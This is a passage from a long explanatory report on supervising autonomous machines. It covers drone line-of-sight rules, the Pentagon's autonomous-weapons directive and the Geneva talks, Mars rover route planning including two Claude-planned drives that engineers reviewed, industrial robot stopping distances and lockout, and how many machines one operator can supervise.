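The United States has a simpler rule. Part 107, which covers commercial drones under 55 pounds, requires almost the same supervision on every flight. The pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, without binoculars, well enough to know its position and heading and to watch for other aircraft. Each pilot may fly only one drone at a time. Extra limits apply above people and near airports, but the pilot must keep the drone in sight whether the area below has 20 people per square kilometer or 3,000. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the line-of-sight requirement case by case.

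This arrangement is easy to understand and enforce. It also makes the two power-line inspections impractical without a waiver, because a pilot would have to follow the drone along the line. The pilot's eyesight limits the flight even where a crash would probably hurt nobody.

The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 to allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) identifies potential uses in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. Companies would need a permit for lower-risk work and a certificate for higher-risk work. A permit for package delivery, for example, would cover up to 100 active drones weighing up to 55 pounds each. A certificate would allow heavier aircraft and flights over more densely populated areas, but the company would need a formal safety management system and would face closer FAA oversight. Like SORA,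 the proposal ties the operator's duties to how many people are below, but it uses a few broad categories instead of a score.

The pilot's job would be split between an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for the company's flights as a whole, and flight coordinators, who would watch over individual flights and step in when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate, because the drones would largely fly themselves and the coordinator would give them simple commands. A coordinator might also watch several aircraft at once, which researchers have tested with one supervisor for three aircraft.

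Part 107 makes the drone's pilot responsible for watching for other aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, drones would detect other aircraft largely from the position signals those aircraft broadcast. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that crewed aircraft without such equipment would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. There are exceptions around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Giving way seems a doubtful safeguard, since the pilot of a small plane may not see a one-meter drone until it is very close. The proposal would shift part of the supervision from the drone's operator to the pilot of another aircraft, who has less information and less time.

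The FAA appears to have its own doubts about this part of the proposal, on which it reopened public comment in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. The final rule went to the White House for review on July 10. It was still there on December 3, four days before the legal deadline for publishing it, so Part 107 and its waivers still governed these flights.

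### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

Supervision usually aims to prevent harm, but a weapon is meant to cause harm, and the error is harming the wrong target. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means that a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, an arrangement called "human on the loop" for other machines.

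The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, because an officer can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out about the earlier version, the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

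The directive adds some conditions an engineer could test. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to end the attack or prompt the operator for further input, which is roughly the equivalent of a safe state. The controls have to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, show the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing has to be realistic and include an enemy trying to defeat the system.

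Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires both approvals again. This is sensible because a change of surroundings can mean that an old error rate is no longer accurate. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

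Four groups of weapons don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against time-critical or mass attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

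The exceptions for defense apply only to "materiel" targets, such as missiles, and not to people. They exist because attacks can arrive too quickly for an operator to approve each interception. A missile that appears 20 kilometers from a ship and travels at 300 meters per second arrives in about 67 seconds. If ten arrive together, one operator has less than seven seconds to identify each missile and approve its interception, so requiring approval would probably result in the loss of the ship.

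Still, the exceptions are broader than this example. An aircraft is materiel too, even with a crew inside, and in 2003 Patriot air-defense batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The case for an exception is also weaker when the weapon is defending an empty drone, because an attack it fails to stop destroys only equipment, while a mistaken interception may kill someone. Even then, the weapon must be tested and allow for human judgment, but it is exempt from the extra scrutiny by senior officials.

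The exception for semi-autonomous weapons has a different weakness. It requires an operator to select the target but doesn't specify how carefully. If software proposes a target and a hurried officer accepts it, the weapon may count as semi-autonomous even though the software did nearly all the selecting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The review would then cover more of the process that leads to a strike.

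### Attempts to revise the directive

Critics have complained for years that nobody knows what an "appropriate" level of judgment is. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) credits the directive with recognizing the value of human judgment but calls the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. The directive's definitions are now disputed too. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for updating them without overhauling them.

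According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes Senator Gallego's objections to the "compressed" timetable. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy might manipulate autonomous weapons into attacking friendly troops or civilians.

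Congress may put both the human judgment requirement and the review process into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would do so. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft specifies much that the directive leaves open. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its attack and take manual control. They would also need adequate monitoring data, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. A central repository would collect records of failures and near misses.

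The draft encourages the military to use autonomous weapons widely and gives much of the testing to an office whose proposed budget the Pentagon has cut by two-thirds. A repository of near misses could be more useful than a better definition because supervisors could use actual error rates, but it would need people to run the tests and read the reports. The draft leaves no room for judgment on nuclear weapons and would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one.

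### The Geneva talks and meaningful human control

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk civilian systems but exempts military ones. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional.

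The result disappointed those who wanted a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty.

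Much of the disagreement concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Its supporters argue that the laws of war require judgments about each particular attack, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A commander can't make that judgment without knowing roughly what a weapon will strike, where and when, and it may then be impossible to hold anyone responsible for the result. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has favored banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't predict well enough. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the targets, duration, area and situations of use, and require that a person be able to intervene in time. In August 2026 its president again called for a legally binding agreement, according to The Irish Times'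 *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The US government prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and has argued that no single level of control suits every weapon. A rule strict enough for a drone that hunts vehicles in a city might forbid a ship from defending itself. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States also pointed out that an operator may control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if the operator only presses a button by reflex to approve whatever the weapon recommends.

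That is a good argument against making approval the test, and the Waymo worker in Austin who answered the taxi's question wrongly is a civilian example. But it doesn't show that the standard should be optional. The Red Cross proposal doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and its limits on targets, time and area would still allow a ship's missile defense. Flexibility is also risky, because a government that alone decides what is "appropriate" can change its mind quickly, as the 90-day order to revise Directive 3000.09 showed. The better objection to a treaty is that, in practice, it may bind only the countries that were never going to build the most worrying weapons.

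Neither phrase is precise enough for an inspector to judge whether a given operator is supervising a weapon well. A rule would need to specify how long the operator has to decide, what evidence the operator sees, and what share of the weapon's mistakes the operator catches in realistic tests. The Red Cross proposal and the Senate draft cover parts of the first two. Drone regulators already set a figure like the third for avoiding collisions, but neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Senate draft sets one for how often an operator must recognize a wrong target.

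## Control when no one can react in time: Mars rovers and industrial robots

When a machine acts too fast or too far away for anyone to step in, people can still control it by deciding beforehand what it may do and by building in limits that stop it without their help. Mars rover operators do both, and a team on Earth spends a whole planning shift preparing a few hours of driving. Factories rely more on built-in limits, because a robot arm can hit a worker beside it before anyone reaches the stop button.

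Mars is on average about 225 million kilometers from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. The delay varies from roughly 4 to 24 minutes, according to *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026). NASA's Perseverance rover averages about 93 meters an hour when it steers itself (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Roving on the Edge*). It would therefore cover about 39 meters between sending a question to Earth and receiving the answer, but its software checks for hazards only 15 meters ahead. In practice the wait is much longer, because the rover exchanges data only during scheduled sessions. *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* (Kuthunur, 2026) reports that guidance from Earth can take a full Martian day, or sol, which is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day.

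The stakes are high because nobody can tow a stuck rover. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) recounts that the Opportunity rover sank into a sand ripple in 2005, and its operators needed 39 sols to get it out. The Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never moved again.

A rover can stop and wait for instructions, but a spacecraft cannot while landing, so NASA leaves landing entirely to the machine. When Perseverance landed on February 18, 2021, the descent took about seven minutes, and radio signals took about eleven to reach Earth. The rover was already on the ground when its controllers learned that it had entered the atmosphere. To land safely, it used a system that compares camera images with a stored map, and it came down a few kilometers from the ancient river delta it was sent to study. People controlled the landing only beforehand, by choosing the landing area, preparing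 the map and testing the system.

### One day of driving

The daily cycle begins when data from the last drive arrive at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the rover and runs the mission. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine during a month of fast driving in 2022. An analyst looks for faults and warnings, checks that all the wheels are on the ground, searches the pictures for hazards near or under the rover, and then gives a "go" or "no-go" for more driving. The radio link is too slow to send everything before the next plan is due, so fault reports and pictures of the ground ahead come first. Data explaining why the software chose a particular path may arrive after that plan is finished.

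Planners then draw the route. They usually choose the first stretch themselves, up to about 30 meters, using a 3D model made from the rover's latest pictures. Beyond that, they rely mostly on images from orbit and set waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. The waypoints are usually at most 100 meters apart, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), although the 2022 team sometimes spaced them at about 120 meters.

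The planners also draw "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones. These are essential because AutoNav, the rover's self-driving software, analyzes only the shape of the ground. It can detect a boulder but not whether a smooth patch of sand is soft, so people have to mark potential sand traps.

Next, software turns the drawing into commands, and other programs simulate them and check them for errors. During the 2022 campaign, a simulation tool failed because the long drives produced a file too large for it. The team canceled that day's drive instead of sending commands it had not simulated. Later it worked around the problem by leaving some drive commands out of the simulation, which kept the rover moving but meant sending those commands unsimulated.

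Once the rover starts driving, nobody can intervene. AutoNav photographs the ground about once per meter, builds a map, and picks a path that is safe for each wheel. The drive ends early if the software finds no safe path, the wheels slip too much, or a motor draws too much current. A separate check, run eight times a second, stops the rover if it tilts more than 25 degrees. Normally, though, an autonomous drive ends when its allotted time runs out. In the 2022 campaign, the analysts gave only one "no-go", after a software bug restarted the rover's computer mid-drive.

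The rover's position estimate also gets worse as it drives, so the software gradually enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the safe areas. On one drive in 2022, the planned route ran through a narrow corridor between two craters. After about 470 meters of driving under that plan, the enlarged keep-out zones had closed the corridor, and the rover stopped, as its planners had expected. The planners used new pictures to work out its position and then sent it through.

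Stops of this kind should now be rarer. In February 2026 Perseverance began to locate itself by comparing its own panoramas with a map made from orbit. The process takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimeters. When the team tested the method on 264 earlier stops, it located the rover correctly every time. That record is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%, by the statistical reasoning that Lonkar applies to financial software.

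The new software runs on a commercial processor originally added to communicate with the mission's helicopter. The processor's memory has developed faults, so the software repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimeters. On its first full use, one attempt failed and the next two matched. Repeating the calculation guards against random memory errors, but an error in the map could make both results wrong in the same way.

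Planners sometimes extend a drive without knowing where the rover is. When data arrive too late for the day shift, they can resend the previous commands with more waypoints at the end, and a stored counter lets the rover resume where it stopped. Perseverance once covered almost 700 meters over three sols this way. The analysts who approved each extension had seen data only from an earlier drive. The risk was reasonable because the rover would stop by itself if it found no safe path, but the same approval would provide little protection if a machine couldn't stop reliably.

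Scheduling decisions are also moving onto the rover. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes onboard software that makes them on the spot, to waste less time and energy.

### Choosing a driving mode for the terrain

The planners can give the rover more or less freedom on each part of a drive. The table shows how it had covered its first 42.3 kilometers, up to December 11, 2025. (The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%.)

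| Driving mode | What the rover does | Where planners use it | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hazards | Maps the ground and steers around obstacles and keep-out zones | Long drives over ground that AutoNav can handle | 75.3% |
| Stop at hazards | Follows the planners' path but halts before an obstacle | Rarely | 0.6% |
| Follow the path | Follows the planners' path without using its map to judge the ground | Nearby ground that people can see clearly, or terrain too complex for AutoNav | 23.4% |

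NASA and the rover team often say that Perseverance has driven more than 90% of its distance autonomously. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) defines autonomous driving to include drives on which the rover mapped the ground while following the planners' path. Those drives made up about 15% of the distance in September 2024. The rover did not use its maps to avoid obstacles on them, so 75% is a better estimate of how much of the distance it steered by itself. An earlier paper by the team, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023), uses more careful wording, stating that AutoNav "evaluated" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometers.

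Even 75% is far higher than the share for earlier rovers. Opportunity's software evaluated only 2.4 kilometers in 14 years. NASA (2026) announced in October that Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. In *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, Gough (2026) gives AutoNav much of the credit.

AutoNav did well partly because people chose where it would drive. In 2022 the delta was 2.4 kilometers away in a straight line, across rocks and sand. The planners chose a 4.8-kilometer detour across easier ground, where they expected the rover to cover 200 to 250 meters per sol instead of less than 50. The rover drove itself for almost 95% of the campaign. Because people had picked the terrain to suit AutoNav, that figure would be a poor guide to how the software would do on the direct route.

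The rover reached more difficult terrain in March 2024. For two months, AutoNav's cautious settings ruled out nearly every path, so human planners took over and drove the rover only as far as they could see in its pictures. Those drives averaged 43 meters, about a third of the 130-meter average for self-driven ones.

The team responded by loosening some of AutoNav's limits. At first, the software could plan routes only over slopes of up to 16 degrees. Engineers raised this limit to 20 degrees in April 2024 and to 24 in August, after thousands of simulated drives showed continued safe behavior. They left the emergency limit at 25 degrees. The rover could then climb steeper slopes, but the gap between the steepest planned slope and an emergency stop had shrunk from nine degrees to one. A 2025 software update was ready before engineers had tested all its driving features, because their test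 rover on Earth was missing some wheel motors. They installed the update but kept the untested features switched off.

The team supervises Perseverance's arm more closely than its driving. Before the rover carries out each arm movement, the team on the ground uses detailed models to check that it will avoid a collision. Grinding occasionally shatters the rock, so after the rover grinds a patch, it always waits for people to look at the result before it places delicate instruments a few centimeters above the surface.

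To save time, the team later relaxed some of its checks before grinding. Where an error would cause only a needless stop or a disappointing measurement, planners now allow for 87% of the possible error in the arm's position. Where an error could damage the rover, they still allow for 99.7%. Together with a tool that cut the analysis from hours to seconds, this reduced the job from three planning cycles to two. None of the first six attempts stopped needlessly. That is a small sample, but the change carried little risk because the team had first separated errors that waste a day from errors that could end the mission.

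### The two drives that Claude planned

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 meters along waypoints generated by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL describes the route as planned "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes engineers reviewing the plans and making minor changes. The published accounts, taken together, give this division of work:

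| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Supply data and lessons from years of driving the rover | JPL engineers |
| Study orbital images and slopes, place waypoints and write the commands | Claude |
| Criticize and revise the first version of the route | Claude |
| Run the commands through a virtual copy of the rover | JPL engineers |
| Compare the plans with ground-level pictures and adjust them | JPL engineers and rover drivers |
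| Set the first stretch of the December 10 drive | Rover drivers |
| Choose the exact path between waypoints | The rover's own software |

Claude built the route from ten-meter segments. The simulation then checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the rover's software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards. When engineers reviewed the plans, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments.

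NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that people helped shape the route. Its map marks a short opening stretch on December 10 that the rover drivers chose from the rover's own pictures, as they do on ordinary drives. It also marks keep-in zones that the self-driving software, AutoNav, could not leave. Within them, AutoNav compared possible paths from moment to moment. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a replay that lets planners see afterwards why AutoNav chose one path over another.

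JPL's phrase is therefore accurate at most for the first draft of the waypoints. Anthropic's version is more believable on this point, because a company promoting its model has little reason to invent human corrections. The accounts also differ about what Claude saw. JPL says it used the same imagery and data as human planners, but it evidently did not have the ground-level pictures.

As the change at the ripples shows, this review was useful because the reviewers had time to look and had evidence that the planner lacked. Nobody has reported what would have happened without the change. The rover might have managed anyway, since AutoNav and the limit on wheel slip were still active.

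Even with 500,000 variables, a simulation can only test a plan against what its designers know about the ground. In autumn 2024 the rover team thought a slope called Summerland Trail would be simple to cross, because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The slope was so loose that drive after drive ended early. Neither the planners nor their tools had predicted this, but the rover's onboard limit on slip protected it.

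Two successful drives are also weak evidence of how often such plans would fail. Even a planner that failed three times out of four would succeed twice in a row about 6% of the time. The drives did show that Claude could write commands that worked and a route that experts were willing to send after small changes.

Engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve the time needed to plan a route, which would help a short-staffed team. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the group that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill, cutting its size by more than half, and JPL replaced only 40% of them. The shortage could also tempt the mission to shorten its reviews. That would be a mistake at least until the model gets the ground-level pictures, because those pictures led to the one correction that Anthropic describes.

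### Stopping an industrial robot

A factory worker may be only a step away from a robot, so there is often less than a second to intervene. The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 of its 2025 edition covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the whole installation, including fences, sensors and tools. The new edition also includes rules for people and robots that share a workspace, previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066.

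The simplest safeguard is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping, which come from the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1:

- **Category 0:** the system cuts power to the motors at once, and the brakes stop the arm.
- **Category 1:** the motors slow the arm under control, and then the system cuts their power.
- **Category 2:** the motors slow the arm under control, and their power stays on.

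Category 0 still works if the controller has failed, but the arm may swing off its path as it stops. Category 1 keeps the arm on its path but needs the controls to keep working a moment longer. An emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button, must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop, which a gate switch or sensor triggers automatically, can also be category 2 if a safety system monitors the stationary arm.

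The 2025 edition calls that last arrangement a monitored standstill. If a worker places a new part in the robot's gripper every minute, for example, the robot stops each time the worker enters but keeps its motors powered, and the safety system cuts the power if the arm moves. Work can resume as soon as the worker leaves. Cutting the power each time would be slower and wear out the brakes, and people are most likely to defeat safeguards that annoy them.

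Restarting needs its own safeguard because someone may still be inside the cell after the gate closes. After someone has entered a fenced cell, a person normally has to press a reset button outside the fence, at a spot with a clear view of the danger zone. This keeps a human in the loop to check one thing, whether anyone is still inside. The reset only permits a restart, and a separate command sets the robot in motion. If equipment blocks part of the view, the designer has to add another safeguard, such as a sensor that detects people inside the cell.

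Sometimes a person has to be close to a moving robot, for example to teach it a new task by guiding it from point to point. In the standard's reduced-speed manual mode, the robot's tool may move at no more than 250 millimeters per second, and the robot moves only while the person keeps pressing a hold-to-run control. The person also holds a three-position enabling switch that permits movement only in the middle position. The robot stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

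During a one-second reaction, a robot moves 25 centimeters at 250 millimeters per second, but a meter at a working speed of one meter per second. The low speed gives the person time to respond, and the switch makes the robot stop by default if they don't, whereas under a veto it would continue. This protects the person holding the switch much better than it protects a colleague they haven't noticed.

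### How far away a person needs to be

Some robots work at full speed without a fence and stop when a sensor detects someone too close. The designer has to calculate a distance at which the robot can still come to rest before the person reaches it. In simplified form, the formula is

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + M.

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's speed toward the person. T_r is the time needed to detect the person and send the stop signal, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance it travels while stopping. M is a margin for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.

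Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 meters per second, a standard figure for walking speed, and the robot moves toward them at 1 meter per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to sense the person, then 0.3 seconds and 0.15 meters to stop, and the margin is 0.15 meters. The person covers 0.64 meters before the robot stops, and the robot covers 0.10 meters before it begins to brake. Adding the stopping distance and the margin brings the total to 1.04 meters.

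In the second row of the table, a watcher replaces the sensor and needs one second to notice the person and press a button. In the third row, the sensor remains but the robot moves at only 0.25 meters per second, assuming that it brakes equally hard.

| Arrangement | Person's movement | Robot's movement before braking | Stopping distance | Margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, robot at 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 1.04 m |
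| Watcher, robot at 1 m/s | 2.08 m | 1.00 m | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 3.38 m |
| Sensor, robot at 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.15 m | 0.46 m |

(The last row adds up to 0.46 before rounding.)

Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 meters to the distance needed between the person and the robot, because both are moving. A watcher who always reacted in one second would need more than three times as much distance as the sensor. Real watchers also look away, and no distance is enough if the watcher never presses the button. People should give this job to a machine, provided that the sensor is reliable.

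The calculated distance is safe only if its assumptions hold. A person running at 3 meters per second would need 1.60 meters, so a robot set for 1.04 meters could still be moving when the runner reached it. Worn brakes or a heavy load can make the robot take longer to stop, and a sensor may have blind spots. The standard also allows a robot to touch people if the force and pressure are limited. This removes the need for a separation distance but restricts the robot's speed and what it can carry, and a robot that is safe to touch by itself is still dangerous if it holds a knife.

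### Bypassed guards and maintenance

These safeguards work best during normal production, but many serious accidents happen when someone is cleaning, repairing or restarting a robot. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths over 26 years. Robots moving under their own power struck the victims in 78% of the cases, and many of those workers were doing maintenance. The study doesn't measure how much time people spent near robots, so it can't show how much more dangerous an hour of maintenance is than an hour of production.

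In 1984 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health investigated the death of a die-casting worker in Michigan. He had apparently got past a safety rail while a robot was running, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor. Passing the rail did not stop the robot, and it pinned him against a steel pole. He had 15 years of experience in die casting and had completed a week of robot training three weeks earlier, so he presumably knew not to enter while the robot was running.

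Workers can also be hurt when they enter a robot's work area to fix a fault. In June 2016, at an Alabama car-parts factory run by Ajin USA, a 20-year-old worker and several colleagues entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot suddenly restarted and crushed her. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, said the company had failed to use procedures to shut off and lock out the machine's power.

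With a lockout, each worker puts a personal padlock on the power switch before entering and keeps the key. Nobody can restart the robot until every worker has come out and removed their own lock. The padlock gives control to the person who would get hurt, instead of relying on someone outside to judge when to press a reset button. But lockout takes time, and a worker who expects to clear a fault in ten seconds may be tempted to skip it, especially if the fault recurs many times in a shift.

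Workers bypass guards often enough that designers should expect it. In 2006 the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers estimated, from a survey of safety specialists, that workers permanently or temporarily bypass about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The survey wasn't specific to robots, but it suggests that telling workers to follow the rules isn't enough. If a guard makes routine work much slower, a better solution is a safe way to do that work, such as clearing jams from outside the fence.

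Switching off a safeguard can be reasonable when another limit on the same danger replaces it. In December 2024, a protective function kept stopping Perseverance because the ground was too featureless for its cameras to track its movement. For one drive, the planners disabled that function in advance and instead required a successful measurement of movement at least once every 20 meters. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 meters without moving forward, and the ground had proved firm. A worker who tapes down a gate switch to save time usually puts nothing in its place, and the next person to enter may not know that opening the gate no longer stops the robot.

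## How many machines one operator can supervise

A whole team operates a single Mars rover, but companies that run drones or driverless taxis want one person to supervise many machines. How many one person can supervise depends on how often each machine needs help, how long the help takes, and how many machines need it at the same time.

### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise at once without performance falling. The simplest formula is

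fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

Fan-out, the number of machines one operator can supervise, is NT/IT + 1. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses it to measure a robot's autonomy. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore the machine to acceptable performance. If a machine runs well for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out is 20/2 + 1 = 11. While one machine runs for 20 minutes, the operator can help ten others for 2 minutes each, then return to the first when it needs attention again.

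That timetable leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each machine in the example takes up 2 minutes in every 22, so seven machines keep the operator busy 64% of the time and eight machines 73%. By that standard, the operator should supervise seven machines, not 11. In a simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, where several operators shared a group of robots, operators also seemed to be more effective below their maximum capacity.

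In 2004, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea on people racing for cash prizes. In earlier trials without prizes, some participants had just sat out the time and collected their pay. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, to search simulated mazes for ten targets, and the researchers measured the average number of robots moving.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out, crowded maze (35% obstacles) | Fan-out, more open maze (22% obstacles) |
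|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and tries to keep going | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around it | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The most capable robots had a fan-out of nine in the open maze but five in the crowded one. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, lowered the crowded-maze figure from five to four. When the researchers made the bouncing robots five times faster, their fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 because the robots ran into trouble sooner. A fan-out figure may therefore not hold if the machine, its surroundings or the operator's display changes.

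Olsen and Wood's own formula divides the time a robot keeps making progress after a command by the interaction time, with no "plus one". They had first tried to measure neglect time by placing robots at random in a maze and timing them until they got stuck, but this gave figures that were much too high because people didn't trust the robots to sort out small problems and stepped in early. A company that measures how long its machine *can* run alone may overestimate its fan-out for the same reason. The experiment was also easier than most real work because the simulated robots never crashed, and a moving robot counted toward fan-out whether or not anyone was supervising it well.

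### Waiting for a busy operator

The simple formula assumes that help arrives the moment a machine needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added the waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Suppose each machine in the earlier example waits an average of half a minute for a busy operator and another two and a half minutes for the operator to notice the problem. The denominator rises from 2 minutes to 5, and the fan-out falls from 11 to 5.

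To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defenses. Participants had to change the plan whenever threats or targets changed. One group worked from a table of text, a second from a timeline, and a third from a timeline that also showed upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

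In the busier sessions, including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. About 72% of the waiting came from operators not realizing that a drone needed them, rather than from queues. These lapses lasted more than four minutes on average, while a wait in the queue lasted 35 seconds. The 36% drop was for the veto arrangement, so even operators with little left to do by hand lost track of their drones.

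The recommendations seem to have backfired. People who received them became absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods, sometimes created a new conflict by following the advice, and could not effectively control even four drones in the busier sessions. Only three people used each display, so the ranking of the displays is tentative. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in minutes don't directly apply to real missions.

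After turning to a machine, the operator needs more time to recall what it was doing and why. Olsen and Wood call this context switching and count it as part of the interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate it from the rest of the operator's thinking. Switching time probably grows as the machines and their situations become more varied, and queues certainly grow as machines are added. The formula treats both times as fixed, so it gives an upper limit and is a poor basis for deciding how many people to hire.

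An operator can handle more machines by commanding them as a group. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The fan-out formula assumes that each machine needs its own order, but these robots were part of a program on swarm tactics, where one order can direct many machines. The supervisor's measured workload still repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

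The other approach is to let many operators share one queue, which can keep them busy while still answering almost every request immediately. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive independently and at random, 70% of requests have to wait if a single operator is busy 70% of the time. If 70 operators share a queue and each is busy 70% of the time, only about 0.3% of requests have to wait, because somebody is nearly always free.

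All of this assumes that requests are independent. Daw (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, calculated how likely a remote support center for driverless cars is to exceed its capacity when requests arrive in large batches. A center with plenty of staff for scattered requests can still fail when hundreds of cars encounter the same problem at once.

### Staffing driverless taxis

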